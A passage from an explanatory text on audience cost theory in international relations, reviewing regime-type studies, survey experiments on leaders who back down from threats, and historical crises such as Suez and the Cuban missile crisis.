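Weeks looked at how targets responded to 1,582 military threats and uses of force after 1945. If a challenger's threats are credible, its targets should resist with force less often. She used this indirect measure because counting the leaders who had suffered for backing down would create a selection effect. Leaders who expect a high cost avoid putting themselves in that position, so the largest costs are the hardest to observe.

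Like earlier researchers, Weeks found that democracies appeared to have an advantage when she grouped all autocracies together. Most of that advantage disappeared when she separated the autocracies. She controlled for factors such as military power, distance and the issue in dispute.

| Challenger | Can insiders or voters act together? | Can outsiders tell that they could? | Chance that the target resists |
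|---|---|---|---|
| Stable democracy | yes | yes | about 27% |
| Single-party regime | yes | yes | about 27% |
| Monarchy ruled by a family | yes | yes | about 27% |
| Military regime | yes | yes | about 37% |
| New democracy | sometimes | no | 44% |
| Personalist regime | no | no such threat to see | 48% |

The estimate for military regimes is too imprecise to rule out 27 per cent. Targets also resisted unsettled new autocracies significantly more often than they resisted stable democracies. Kings who ruled alone met somewhat more resistance too, but the difference was not statistically significant. The pattern held when Weeks left out individual countries involved in many disputes, such as the Soviet Union and Iraq. Democracy scores did not explain the differences among autocracies, so personalist regimes were not simply the least democratic ones.

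Weeks's test still doesn't measure whether anyone punishes a leader. Targets might instead resist personalist dictators because they think such rulers need their armies at home and would find a war unusually damaging. Weeks considers this unlikely, partly because a dictator with little to fear from his own people can ignore casualties, but she can't rule it out with her data.

Kurizaki and Whang (2015), in *Detecting Audience Costs in International Disputes*, used a statistical model of crisis bargaining to estimate the costs that leaders avoided as well as those they incurred. They found audience costs in various kinds of regime, with larger costs for democratic leaders. This challenges Weeks's conclusion, but the two results may be compatible, because democratic leaders can face higher costs than autocrats on average without facing higher costs than leaders who answer to a well-organised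 politburo.

Another objection some scholars raise to the idea of a democratic advantage is that leaders are harder to punish when they have a large winning coalition, the group whose support they need to stay in office. A president with tens of millions of supporters can disappoint a few million of them over a foreign crisis and survive, especially if most people vote on other issues. A general who depends on a dozen fellow officers can't lose many of them and stay in power.

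The evidence does not clearly support this objection. When Weeks used coalition size as her only measure of regime type, she found that challengers with larger coalitions met less resistance. Once she added her own categories, size had no significant effect. The members' freedom to organise seems to matter more than their number.

### Protests that a government can permit or suppress

Ordinary people in an autocracy can sometimes become an audience too, if the government lets them. Weiss (2013), in *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China*, argues that nationalist demonstrations can show a foreign rival that the Chinese government would find it dangerous to back down. People protesting against a foreign country may turn on their own rulers, and dispersing them is difficult and risky. The government therefore takes a visible risk when it allows protests, and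 indicates that it wants room to compromise when it stops them.

Weiss compares two crises between China and the United States. In 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, the Chinese government allowed large anti-American protests. In 2001, after an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter, it prevented them. Weiss finds that these choices affected how resolute American officials believed China to be.

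The argument requires protest to be hard to stop once it has begun. Suppose conceding in front of an angry crowd would cost the government 60, but it could first clear the streets at a cost of 10 and then concede quietly. The crowd would then add only 10 to the cost of backing down. Slantchev had a similar doubt about anti-Japanese demonstrations in China, an example Weiss suggested to him. He thought a Japanese prime minister might reasonably expect the Chinese government to end the protests before they got out of hand, since every protest gives people practice in organising.

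There is also some evidence that the Chinese public minds broken threats. In *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises*, Weiss and Dafoe (2019) found that Chinese survey respondents disapproved more of inaction after an explicit threat, but approved of vague bluster.

### Why punish a leader who was right to back down?

Once a leader has sensibly backed down, his voters have a commitment problem of their own. They may wish he had expected them to remove him for backing down, because the rival might then have yielded. But removing him now won't change how the crisis ended.

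Fearon argued that citizens would want to commit to punishing a leader who escalates and then backs down, much as an employer might write a penalty into a contract. Slantchev objects that "wishing a commitment does not make it credible." If it did, the leader could bind himself just as well by promising to resign.

Slantchev adds that if voters and their leader want the same things, voters have no reason to punish him even when his policy fails, since he did what they would have done. They have a reason only if they suspect that he acted against their interests or is less able than they had thought. Smith (1998) models the suspicion of incompetence in *International Crises and Domestic Politics*. A leader's ability affects how a crisis turns out, so voters can learn about his ability from the result. In Smith's model, able leaders make threats and carry them out if necessary, while less able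 ones make no threats. Voters would take a retreat as a sign of incompetence and replace the leader with someone they expect to do better. The punishment is credible because it would serve the voters' own interest.

However, no leader in this equilibrium ever makes a threat and then backs down, so voters cannot learn from experience what a retreat means. Slantchev points out that Smith has to assume voters would think the worst of a leader who backed down. He also notes that bluffing can be the best policy, in which case voters can infer little about a leader's competence from a failed bluff.

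How much voters should learn about a leader's competence from a retreat depends on how much more often incompetent leaders back down than competent ones. Suppose voters first think the leader is equally likely to be competent or incompetent. If incompetent leaders retreat after three threats in ten and competent ones after one in ten, voters who see a retreat should raise their estimate of the chance that he is incompetent from one half to three quarters. If both retreat equally often because bluffing is good strategy, voters should not change their estimate.

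Voters might also punish a leader to protect the country's reputation. Weeks describes how even people who agreed with backing down might replace the leader, because a successor could bargain without the damage from the failed bluff. This works if foreigners distrust only the leader, but it achieves much less if they distrust the country. According to Slantchev, voters must also care more about the damage than the leader does, because otherwise he would already have taken it into account when deciding whether to back down. Slantchev doubts that voters often care more.

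The remaining possibility is Fearon's contract. Political scientists have worked out what such a rule would look like if voters could commit to it in advance. Suppose a country holds 40 per cent of a disputed territory and its leader can demand more. Only he knows his army's chance of winning a war, which could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent. The rival answers a demand with an offer, and the leader either accepts it or fights for the whole territory. He values keeping office as much as the entire territory, but bears only half the cost of war that an ordinary citizen does. Voters can see whether he settled, but not the terms.

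The table gives one version of the best rule for each of two cases. In the first, war costs the leader's citizens a tenth of the territory's value and the rival a fifth. In the second, war costs the citizens half of that value and the rival two fifths.

| What the leader does | Chance of keeping office if war is cheap | Chance of keeping office if war is costly |
|---|---|---|
| Makes no demand | 100% | 100% |
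| Makes a demand and settles | 70% | 50% |
| Makes a demand and fights | 65% | 65% |

In both cases, voters treat leaders worse for making a demand and then settling than for never making a demand. If they didn't, leaders with weak armies would make demands too, and the rival would offer less. Because voters do treat them worse, only leaders with a better than even chance of winning make demands, and the rival offers 70 per cent of the territory when the losses from war are small and 90 per cent when they are large.

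Under the best rule, voters treat a leader who settles worse than one who fights only when war is costly. The penalty then makes him so willing to fight that the rival offers terms he will always accept, and no war occurs. When the costs of war are low, the leader fights if his chance of winning exceeds 80 per cent. He bears less of the cost than his citizens do, so voters have to discourage him, or he would fight more often than they would like. The best rule therefore supports Fearon's intuition only in part, even if voters can commit to it.

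Voters do better still if they can see the terms of a settlement. They can then threaten to dismiss the leader if he accepts less than a certain amount, and the rival offers that amount to avoid a war. The voters never have to carry out the threat, so a historian would find no punished leaders even though the threat had secured a better settlement.

This assumes that voters will follow the rule. In the costly-war case with secret terms, the leader has more than doubled the country's share of the territory without a war, yet the rule requires voters to give him only an even chance of keeping his job. If they think he is even slightly better than his likely successor, they will want to keep him. If they see no difference between the two, they lose nothing by either following the rule or ignoring it.

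## What survey experiments find about punishing leaders who back down

It is hard to learn from history how voters react to a sensible retreat, because of the selection effect that led Weeks to study the targets of threats instead. *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (2019), a post on the international politics blog Duck of Minerva, explains how survey experiments avoid this problem. Researchers invent a crisis and randomly assign what the leader does in it.

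In the standard version, every respondent reads about the same foreign invasion. Some read that the president stayed out of it, and others that he threatened to use force and then didn't. The invasion succeeds either way, so if approval differs between the groups by more than chance would explain, the empty threat must be responsible. Political scientists measure the audience cost by this difference.

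### The original experiment

Most later experiments copy one that Tomz published in 2007. In 2004 he surveyed 1,127 American adults about a crisis in which one country invades another. Half the respondents read that the president stayed out, and half read that he made a threat and did not carry it out. Tomz randomly varied the invader's strength, motives and form of government, and whether the invasion would affect American safety and prosperity, so that the result would not depend on the details of one crisis.

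Among respondents whose president stayed out, 33 per cent disapproved of how he handled the situation, compared with 49 per cent among those whose president made an empty threat. The audience cost was therefore 16 percentage points, with a margin of error from 10 to 22. This supports Fearon's assumption that people at home mind a retreat, although about half of the respondents in the empty-threat group did not disapprove.

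Tomz also asked people why they disapproved. *Backing Out or Backing In?* (Levy, McKoy and colleagues, 2015) reports that 72 per cent cited the president's inconsistency. The figure falls to 61 per cent excluding respondents who thought him incompetent for misreading the situation. Most worried about the country's reputation for resolve, while a minority objected to the dishonesty itself.

Tomz's results on escalation fit less well with Fearon's model, in which the audience cost rises before any fighting starts. Tomz found a higher cost when the president backed down after fighting had begun, but adding a display of force to a verbal threat before any fighting made no difference.

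### Stronger words and lost wars

Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, suspected that a president's choice of words could increase the political penalty for later backing down. In 2006 they gave 10,400 Americans a story in which a foreign government massed troops on a smaller neighbour's border and then invaded. When the president had said he would stay out, 40 per cent approved. When he had said that the United States would "not tolerate" the invasion and then did nothing, 25 per cent approved. When he had said that the American military would protect the smaller country and then did nothing, 16 per cent approved.

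The specific threat therefore lost him 24 points and the vague one 15. Trager and Vavreck illustrate the difference with two real presidents. George H. W. Bush said that Iraq's aggression against Kuwait would not stand, but not what he would do about it. John F. Kennedy told a television audience that ships carrying offensive weapons to Cuba would be turned back. They think Kennedy would have suffered more for doing nothing.

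Trager and Vavreck ran a second experiment in 2008, with 2,500 respondents, to test whether the audience cost was large enough to make a threat binding. In two of the scenarios, the president went to war, and the fighting lasted a year and killed more than 4,000 American troops.

| What the president did | Approve |
|---|---|
| Said he would stay out, and did | 35% |
| Threatened, then backed down | 24% |
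| Threatened, fought and failed | 40% |
| Threatened, fought and succeeded | 55% |

A president who cared only about these ratings would carry out his threat even if he were certain to lose the war. Fearon's theory requires this if threats are to bind leaders who would probably lose.

There are two reasons to be careful with the result. First, approval for staying out was no higher, and if anything lower, than approval for losing a war. Respondents read about the deaths in a single sentence, and a public that had lived through a year of failed war probably would not be so forgiving. Second, the audience cost was only 11 points, less than half the figure for a similar threat in the 2006 experiment. Trager and Vavreck warn against comparing the two experiments directly because their descriptions of the crisis differed slightly. But if slight differences can matter this much, no single figure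 should be taken as the size of the audience cost.

### Breaking a promise to stay out

In his inaugural address in 1861, Abraham Lincoln declared that there would be no invasion of the southern states, but by the end of June he had authorised an offensive in Virginia. People who object when leaders act against their word should mind this as much as an empty threat. Earlier experiments had tested only threats, but Levy and colleagues tested both kinds of reversal in a 2014 survey of 2,226 Americans. Of these experiments, theirs comes closest to testing a broken promise of restraint.

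| The president said the United States would | He then | Approve | Approve if new information prompted the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| stay out | stayed out | 51% | |
| stay out | sent troops | 41% | 51% |
| send troops | stayed out | 29% | 65% |
| send troops | sent troops | 53% | |

Levy and colleagues isolated the effect of a president's words by comparing presidents who took the same action. Among presidents who stayed out, the one who had threatened to go in ("backing out") was 22 points less popular. Among those who sent troops, the one who had promised not to ("backing in") was 12 points less popular.

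The table also shows how much the president's opening statement changed his political incentives. After promising to stay out of the war, he was 10 points more popular if he stayed out than if he joined. After threatening to go in, he was 24 points more popular if he joined. The statement therefore shifted the advantage by 34 points, from staying out to joining. These figures suggest that a promise of restraint can also constrain a leader, though less than a threat can.

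Levy and colleagues suggest that people minded the broken promise less because they may have heard "we will stay out" as "we will stay out for now", whereas the threat stated exactly what would trigger it. People were also 8 points more likely to assume that the president had learned something new when he broke his promise to stay out than when he backed down from his threat.

Respondents were more than 30 points more likely to think other countries would disbelieve America's future promises and threats, whether the president backed in or backed out. But backing out also raised the share who thought the president incompetent by more than 30 points, while backing in raised it by only 8. When a president broke his promise by backing in, respondents seem to have concluded that his word was worth less, but not that he was bad at his job.

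The finding about broken promises may not be robust. *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* (2022) reports a repeat of the experiment, run in the summer of 2021. Backing out was again unpopular, but people supported a president who backed in as much as one who had been consistent. The original sample came from an online marketplace for paid tasks, and 86 per cent of participants were under 44. Either the original result was specific to its time and sample, or the public's dislike of broken promises depends on circumstances that nobody has yet identified.

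The president in the story breaks his promise to stay out of a war and takes on a burden to help a country under attack, and some respondents may have admired him for it. Most broken promises of restraint instead benefit whoever breaks them, as when a government cheats on a disarmament agreement or a company sells a product it had promised to hold back. People might mind that more, but Levy and colleagues did not test whether they do.

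### Disliking the threat itself

In *Decomposing Audience Costs*, Kertzer and Brutger (2016) distinguish two reasons people punish a leader for an empty threat. The inconsistency cost is the punishment for not following through, and the belligerence cost is for threatening force at all. The standard experiment can't separate them because it compares a president who threatens force and backs down with one who stays out without making a threat. Kertzer and Brutger therefore suspect that such experiments overstate how much people care about inconsistency.

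The four approval ratings in the table give a rough idea of the split. Suppose people take b points off for a threat, whatever comes of it, and i points off for any gap between word and deed. A president who backs out loses both, so b + i = 22. A president who backs in loses only i, and the president he is compared with, who threatened and went in, loses only b, so i − b = 12. Solving the two equations gives

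i = 17 and b = 5

with a margin of error of about 5 points on each. About three quarters of the cost of backing out would then be a penalty for inconsistency. If backing in costs nothing, as in the repeat of the experiment, i and b are equal and inconsistency accounts for only half. (The calculation assumes that people mind inconsistency equally in both directions. Their answers about competence give some reason to doubt it.)

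Of the two costs, only the inconsistency cost gives a leader a reason to carry out his threat. By the time his rival resists, he has already incurred the belligerence cost and can't recover it by fighting, so it is a sunk cost, like the parade near the border. If half of the 22 points are belligerence cost, only 11 belong in c, the cost of breaking his word.

People differ in whether they mind a leader's inconsistency or his belligerence. In *A Dispositional Theory of Reputation Costs*, Brutger and Kertzer (2018) found that hawks worry about what inconsistency does to the country's reputation, while doves worry just as much about the damage from belligerence and intervention. A leader who depends on hawks can therefore commit himself fairly easily by making a threat. One who depends on doves may lose support as soon as he makes the threat and regain some of it by backing down.

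Public reaction also depends on what the dispute is about. *Trade Rage* reports an experiment in which the president either took no action, threatened tariffs and backed down, or threatened tariffs and imposed them. Americans disapproved of the threat but generally supported backing down. A tariff threat would then have a belligerence cost but little or no inconsistency cost, and a trading partner who knew this would have reason to doubt the threat.

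Dislike of threats is not universal, however. In Trager and Vavreck's second experiment, the most popular outcome was a successful threat that led the foreign government to withdraw its troops without a fight. Respondents may have disliked the threat but forgiven it because it succeeded, though any such dislike can't have been strong.

Incompetence is a third possible reason for disapproval, alongside belligerence and inconsistency. *What is the mechanism underlying audience costs?* (2019), whose subtitle names all three, argues that the stories in earlier experiments mix up different causes of disapproval. A president who threatens an invader and doesn't stop him has failed at something he tried, while a president who stays out hasn't tried. Some of the difference in approval may therefore be a penalty for failure, which a leader would also suffer if he had failed without giving his word.

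This would not necessarily be bad for audience cost theory, since voters in Smith's model also punish leaders for seeming incompetent. But it would mean that a leader could escape punishment by persuading voters that he had good reason to change his mind.

### Excuses

The last column of the table suggests that a president can often avoid disapproval for backing down by justifying the decision. Levy and colleagues told some respondents that the president had received new information suggesting that involvement was not in America's interest, and that military experts agreed. This raised approval for backing out from 29 to 65 per cent, which is 14 points higher than for a president who had promised to stay out and done so, and 12 points higher than for one who had carried out his threat.

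The same kind of excuse helped less when a president had promised to stay out and then sent troops. It raised his approval from 41 to 51 per cent, about the level he would have had if he had been consistent.

Levy and colleagues borrowed this test from a 2012 experiment by Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz, which had a similar result. In that experiment, 33 per cent of respondents approved of a president who never got involved, and 39 per cent approved of one who made a threat and then withdrew it because of new information. The difference was small enough to be due to chance.

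Trager and Vavreck found that the audience cost did not fall when the president said that using force was not in America's interests at the time and that he would rely on diplomacy instead. He offered no new facts, and no expert agreed with him. In a follow-up survey, Levy and colleagues tested new intelligence and expert agreement separately and found that either one alone softened the punishment, with new intelligence having a slightly larger effect.

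In the experiment's story, though, respondents learned as a fact that the president had new information. A real president has to convince people of it, usually while his opponents say that he has lost his nerve. So the 65 per cent is best read as a president's approval when everyone believes him.

Even an uncertain excuse can weaken a commitment considerably. Suppose a leader who makes a threat thinks he has an even chance of later finding a reason for backing down that voters would accept. If he backs down, he expects to lose 22 points half the time and gain 14 the other half, an average loss of only 4. His rival can make the same calculation, so a leader known to be good at finding such reasons should have more trouble making credible threats.

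Voters may still be right to accept the excuse if the war really would have been a mistake. But unless they can tell good reasons from bad ones, their willingness to forgive also helps leaders whose reasons are bad.

### Parties and adversaries

Trager and Vavreck tested whether a president's supporters would excuse an empty threat and his opponents would condemn him whatever he did. They found that party had no effect on the basic audience cost, since supporters and opponents alike disliked a president who went back on his word.

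A president's party did affect what respondents thought of one who carried out a threat. After an unsuccessful war, 53 per cent disapproved of a Republican president and 34 per cent disapproved of a Democrat. Trager and Vavreck argue that voters think Republicans are more willing to use force, so they suspect a Republican of having fought unnecessarily and assume that a Democrat had no choice. A Democrat who has made a threat therefore has more reason than a Republican to carry it out, even when defeat is likely.

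The reverse seemed to hold for staying out, at least among independents, 65 per cent of whom disapproved when a Democrat stayed out but only 23 per cent when a Republican did. These figures come from just 47 people, so the exact percentages are unreliable.

Support from the opposition helped most when it was unexpected. A Democratic president's approval rose by 9 points when Republicans in Congress backed his decision to stay out, compared with only 2 points for a Republican president backed by Democrats. But whether the opposition praised or criticised the president had no measurable effect on how much more a specific threat hurt him than a vague one.

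A rival's aggressive rhetoric can also raise the audience costs a leader faces for backing down. McManus (2024), in *Aggressive Rhetoric and Effective Coercion*, discusses an experiment in which Matthew Gottfried and Robert Trager varied how aggressively the adversary spoke. She considers it the strongest evidence so far that tough talk can backfire by raising these costs. A government that wants its rival to give way might do better to speak less aggressively.

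### From disapproval to a lost office

All these experiments measure opinions about an imaginary president. The c in Fearon's theory is a loss that a real leader would try hard to avoid, and several further steps separate those opinions from such a loss.

If one in ten of the people who disapprove of the president's handling of a crisis because of an empty threat also changed their vote because of it, Tomz's 16 points would become 1.6 points of the vote. For a president who expects to win 52 per cent of the vote, with a standard error of 3 points, the chance of defeat would rise from about 25 to about 45 per cent. For one who expects 58 per cent, with the same standard error, it would rise from almost nothing to less than 2 per cent. If each values his office at 100, the same audience cost in the survey means an expected loss of about 20 for the first and about 1 for the second. Neither loss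 would be enough to make the leader who threatened war over his province carry out the threat, since he saves 80 by not fighting.

The one-in-ten figure is a guess that can't be checked with these experiments. Foreign policy is seldom the main issue in an election, and people may vote years after a crisis.

A second objection is that the stories force people to pay attention to the broken threat. Each story is a few sentences long and is mostly about the threat and the failure to carry it out. Trager and Vavreck, following Tomz, also listed the main facts at the top of each page of questions so that nobody would forget them. This makes for a clean experiment, but real voters have no such list. In the formula for the expected cost, this means the chance of detection is 1. If only half of all voters learned that the president had made a threat, and the rest were unaffected, the 16 points would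 shrink to 8.

Levy and colleagues also worried that their own survey may have made the president's change of course more obvious, because it asked people to rate his first announcement before telling them what he did next. They left this question out of a smaller follow-up survey and got much the same results. That rules out the question as a source of exaggeration, but a larger source remains, because the story was still mostly about the president's words and actions.

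Trager and Vavreck accept that people in real crises get their information differently, and that the opposition and the media would give a president less precise control over his audience costs. They reply that a bare story makes cause and effect easier to see, and that approval ratings are closely related to a leader's chances of re-election. Their results also held up as the political climate changed, both in the second survey, taken when President George W. Bush's approval was at its lowest, and in a third, of 664 students after Barack Obama's election. This evidence makes it hard to dismiss the disapproval as a quirk of one survey, but it doesn't establish how much the disapproval would change votes.

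People outside the United States also disapprove of leaders who back down. Davies and Johns (2013), in *Audience Costs Among the British Public*, found audience costs in a survey of 2,235 people in Britain, though their extent varied. Weiss and Dafoe's survey in China suggests that audience costs exist there too.

Perhaps the best reply to the objection about lost office is that a leader acts on the penalty he expects, so an exaggerated fear of voters would constrain him as much as an accurate one. In 2006 Tomz and three of his students put nearly the same story to 47 British members of Parliament and asked how voters would react. Of those who read about an empty threat, 59 per cent thought that most voters would disapprove of the prime minister, compared with 15 per cent of those who read that he stayed out. The difference of 44 points has a wide margin of error, from 19 to 66, but even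 the low end is substantial.

However, the MPs, like the voters, read a story that drew attention to the broken threat. They also predicted disapproval, but that doesn't mean they expected a leader to lose an election over it. During a crisis, a prime minister might worry much more about casualties or the economy.

For a threat to be credible, the other side has to expect the penalty too. In *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, Takei, Moon and Imada (2026) asked 1,404 Americans to consider a crisis from the point of view of the threatened country. Respondents correctly expected the foreign leader to incur an audience cost if he backed down. They expected the cost to be as large for a dictator as for a democratic leader, and found the two leaders' threats equally credible.

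This goes against Fearon's hypothesis that democracies have the advantage. The British MPs told Tomz it might be so because a dictator has nobody to share the blame with and depends on looking strong. It is harder to say whether foreign governments see it the same way. Takei and colleagues surveyed ordinary citizens, but the people who decide whether to give in to a threat usually know far more about the leader who made it, including whether anyone around him can remove him.

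## What past crises and conflict data show

One way to test whether voters punish empty threats in real life, as they do in surveys, is to look at what happened to leaders who backed down. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, mention a test from 2000 that suggested audience costs added nothing to the punishment of democratic leaders. But Schultz (2001), in *Looking for Audience Costs*, showed that a selection effect biases such tests against the theory, because the leaders who would lose most by backing down seldom risk having to do so.

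In a hypothetical group of ten leaders, the first would lose 10 by backing down, the second 20, and so on up to 100. Each wants a prize worth 100 and thinks his rival has a 30 per cent chance of yielding to a threat. None would go to war, so any threat would be a bluff. By the formula in the earlier bluffing example, a leader who would lose 40 needs a 29 per cent chance that the rival yields to make bluffing worthwhile, and one who would lose 50 needs 33 per cent. The four leaders with the least to lose therefore bluff, and the other six keep quiet. If all four bluffs fail, a historian will find an average loss of 25 among the leaders who backed down, although the average for all ten would be 55.

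The historian will also underestimate the difference in audience costs between democracies and dictatorships. Suppose five of the ten leaders are democrats, who would lose 40, 70, 80, 90 and 100, and the rest are dictators. The democrats' costs are 42 higher on average. But the only leaders who bluff are one democrat, whose cost is 40, and three dictators, whose costs average 20, so the historian sees a difference of only 20. Schultz found both biases in simulations.

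American presidents seem to be selective about when they speak publicly in a crisis. In *Going Private*, the political scientist Matthew Baum examined American behaviour in international crises between 1946 and 1994. He found that when the country's security interests were modest, presidents were less likely to speak publicly about a potential adversary, unless they were quite confident of winning a fight.

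Snyder and Borghard think defenders of the theory overstate the selection effect. A penalty can influence leaders only if they run some risk of incurring it, and some leaders do fail to carry out their threats. This is a fair reply to the claim that audience costs can never be observed, but it doesn't remove the bias, because the leaders who risk a bluff are disproportionately those who expect to get away with it. Still, leaders also misjudge their rivals and their voters, so a thorough search should turn up at least a few who backed down and were punished for it.

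### Searching for a punished bluff

Snyder and Borghard reviewed the crises since 1945 in which a democracy threatened an authoritarian state. They sorted the 54 American cases by how clear the threat was and how the crisis ended, and surveyed those of other democracies less formally. They picked the crises that the theory should explain most easily, either because a leader had issued a clear ultimatum or because domestic politics seemed to have trapped him. Their main cases were the Suez crisis of 1956, the war between China and India in 1962, the Cuban missile crisis of the same year, and the Iranian hostage crisis of 1979–81.

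They wanted above all to find a public that had opposed military action before the threat and then punished its leader for not carrying it out. A public that wanted war from the start would turn against a leader who backed down whether or not he had threatened anyone, so its anger would prove little. They found no clear case of a dovish public doing this, and give four reasons why audience costs so rarely matter:

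1. Leaders avoid threats that would bind them. They warn of "grave consequences" and leave open what would trigger a response, and what the response would be. A 1977 study of twentieth-century crises by Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing found no threat that committed a leader to something he had not already been committed to.
2. People care more about whether a policy is good than about whether it matches what the leader said.
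3. People care about their country's honour even if the leader has made no threat. Someone who declines a public challenge loses face without having promised anything.
4. Authoritarian governments don't reason about democratic voters in the way the theory requires.

The first reason means that audience costs operate less often, not that they would be small if a leader made a clear threat. Leaders would have less need for vague language if they could break a clear threat without being punished. The second and third reasons are more damaging to the theory because they concern what happens after a clear threat has failed, and Suez is the best example of this.

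### Suez

On 26 July 1956 President Nasser of Egypt nationalised the Suez Canal, which a British- and French-owned company had operated. The British and French prime ministers, Anthony Eden and Guy Mollet, decided to recover it by force if necessary. They secretly arranged for Israel to invade Egypt and give them a pretext.

Israel attacked on 29 October. Britain and France then gave both sides twelve hours to withdraw ten miles from the canal, and demanded that Egypt let their troops occupy positions along it. They threatened to intervene with whatever force was necessary if either side refused. Egypt refused, and Britain and France bombed its airfields. Days later, they landed a small force at the northern end of the canal. The United States threatened to cut off Britain's access to dollars while the pound was in trouble. The British and French stopped fighting on 6 November and began to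 withdraw.

Few leaders have issued a clearer ultimatum and then fallen so far short of enforcing it. British opinion polls nevertheless show little sign of punishment:

| When | Question | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | The government's handling of Suez | 59% | |
| September | Threatening Egypt with an ultimatum and troops | 34% | 49% |
| 1–2 November | Taking military action | 37% | 44% |
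| 10–11 November | Eden's handling of the situation | 53% | |
| December | Having accepted the ceasefire | 53% | 34% |

More people had opposed an ultimatum than supported one, so many were glad when Eden gave up. The *Guardian* remarked that the government had won credit for stopping a war. Eden resigned in January 1957 because of ill health, though some hawks in his party may have gently encouraged him to go. The Conservatives increased their majority at the next election. In France, satisfaction with Mollet rose from 29 per cent in July 1956 to 39 per cent in March 1957.

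Snyder and Borghard found hardly anyone who criticized Eden for the gap between the ultimatum and what followed. The Labour opposition objected to the use of force and to his lying to Parliament about the arrangement with Israel. Fifteen Conservatives abstained in a confidence vote, but they had wanted a harder line from the beginning.

Nasser doesn't seem to have thought that British public opinion would force Eden to carry out his threat. According to an adviser, Nasser had planned to go into hiding and fight a guerrilla war, but changed his mind after seeing film of a huge anti-war rally in London. Eden's accountability to voters made his threat less credible, because many of them opposed carrying it out.

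Suez has some weaknesses as a test. Eden did use force, although Snyder and Borghard reply that a half-hearted attack should only have increased his embarrassment. American pressure also gave him an obvious excuse, and survey respondents readily forgive a leader who has a good one. The polls also don't show how popular he would have been without the ultimatum. If relief at the ceasefire raised his support by 15 points and the broken threat lowered it by 15, the figures would look much the same. The case therefore can't rule out an audience cost of the size found in surveys. It does show that a leader can make an exceptionally clear threat, fail to enforce it, and suffer no visible loss of support.

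### Iran, India and Cuba

Voters turned against President Jimmy Carter over Iran, where students had seized the American embassy and taken its staff hostage. In April 1980 he said that if further sanctions failed, the only next step he could see was some kind of military action. A rescue attempt failed that month, and he took no other military action. By June, 74 per cent of Americans disapproved of his handling of the crisis.

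Public opinion had hardened before Carter made the threat, so the apparent audience cost may have had another cause. In January, 58 per cent already thought he should have acted more strongly, and by early April 71 per cent agreed that the crisis made the country look weak and helpless. Snyder and Borghard found no direct complaints that his actions didn't match his words. However, no pollster asked about this, so a small additional penalty for the unfulfilled threat is still possible.

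Snyder and Borghard argue that audience costs do not explain why India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, refused to compromise with China over their disputed border, though his case seems at first to fit the theory better. In 1959 Nehru published his uncompromising letters to China, which caused a public outcry. He later reportedly said of a possible exchange of territory, "If I give them that I shall no longer be Prime Minister of India". He refused to compromise, and China attacked in 1962. Snyder and Borghard argue that Nehru had wanted a hard line all along and expected India to win any fight, so his letters only bound him to a position he had already chosen. They also argue that the public opposed concessions because it thought China was an aggressor, not because Nehru had staked his word.

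Snyder and Borghard found the clearest signs of an audience cost in the Cuban missile crisis. In September 1962 President John F. Kennedy warned that the gravest issues would arise if the Soviet Union put offensive missiles in Cuba. When he learned in October that it had done so, he told his advisers that he should have said America didn't care. He thought America would run greater risks by doing nothing now that it had said it would not accept the missiles. A week later he and his brother Robert agreed that the president would have been impeached if he hadn't acted.

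Kennedy may have been thinking of the Soviet reaction when he regretted his warning. He had also issued it partly because hawks at home were already demanding action. Snyder and Borghard conclude that audience costs arise mainly as a secondary complication, when a hawkish public pushes a leader into a threat and would resent him for abandoning it. This role is narrower than the one Fearon proposed because it does not help a leader convince anyone that he will fight against his voters' wishes.

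### What adversaries noticed

In a 2012 article, the historian Marc Trachtenberg went further back, to about a dozen crises between great powers. He found little evidence that democratic leaders had deliberately used public statements to tie their hands, that their opponents believed they had done so, or that this had affected the outcome.

Slantchev (2012), in *Audience Cost Theory and Its Audiences*, replies that two of Trachtenberg's claims conflict. Trachtenberg says that leaders avoid clear public threats because they don't want public opinion to constrain them, but also that opponents ignore such threats. Slantchev asks why opponents would ignore a threat that constrains the leader who makes it.

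A threat may bind a leader without being believed, because foreigners may not understand the leader's politics at home. Snyder and Borghard cite some evidence of this ignorance. Mao Zedong apparently assumed that criticism in the Indian press was the view of the Indian government. Before sending missiles to Cuba, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev ignored his foreign minister's warning that they would cause a political explosion in the United States, and he consulted no experts on the country.

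Slantchev considers Trachtenberg's evidence about opponents thin. In 1878, when Britain threatened war to limit Russia's gains from the Ottoman Empire, the Russian ambassador in London advised his government not to let Britain's warlike mood provoke it. Slantchev points out that the ambassador could have given this advice even if he thought public opinion made it hard for Britain to compromise.

Some of Trachtenberg's own cases also suggest that the domestic penalty can be real. During a dispute with France over Morocco in 1911, the German foreign secretary, Alfred von Kiderlen-Wächter, deliberately stirred up nationalist feeling. The government then suffered heavy political damage for what Germans saw as a humiliating retreat.

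Historians can also agree on the facts of a crisis but disagree about whether it involved an audience cost. In 1898 British and French forces confronted each other at Fashoda, on the upper Nile. Lord Salisbury, the British prime minister, published his diplomatic correspondence, after which he could hardly concede anything. Schultz used the case to illustrate how a government can make it hard for itself to back down. Snyder and Borghard point out that before Salisbury published anything, the public was already furious and the cabinet was pressing him to stand firm. Slantchev thinks it matters less whether Salisbury meant to inflame the public, because the effect was the same.

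Schlesinger and Levy argued in 2021 that leaders may not know about audience costs. If so, a leader might bluff without realising the risk, and historians should find more retreats that audiences punished than the selection effect implies. But leaders could hardly use audience costs deliberately if they didn't know about them.

### Whether democracies' threats work better

Statisticians can avoid the problem of missing retreats by studying how opponents respond to threats, as Weeks did. If democratic leaders face higher audience costs, as Fearon suggested, their threats should succeed more often. *Still Looking for Audience Costs*, by Gartzke and Lupu, lists several early findings that seemed to support this. Crises between democracies went through fewer steps of escalation, democratic leaders were less likely to back down, and democracies that started disputes met less resistance.

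Downes and Sechser challenged these results in 2012. They found that the two standard datasets consisted mostly of border violations, minor skirmishes, incidents with fishing boats and other events in which nobody had demanded anything. The data also did not separate governments that won through threats from those that took what they wanted by force.

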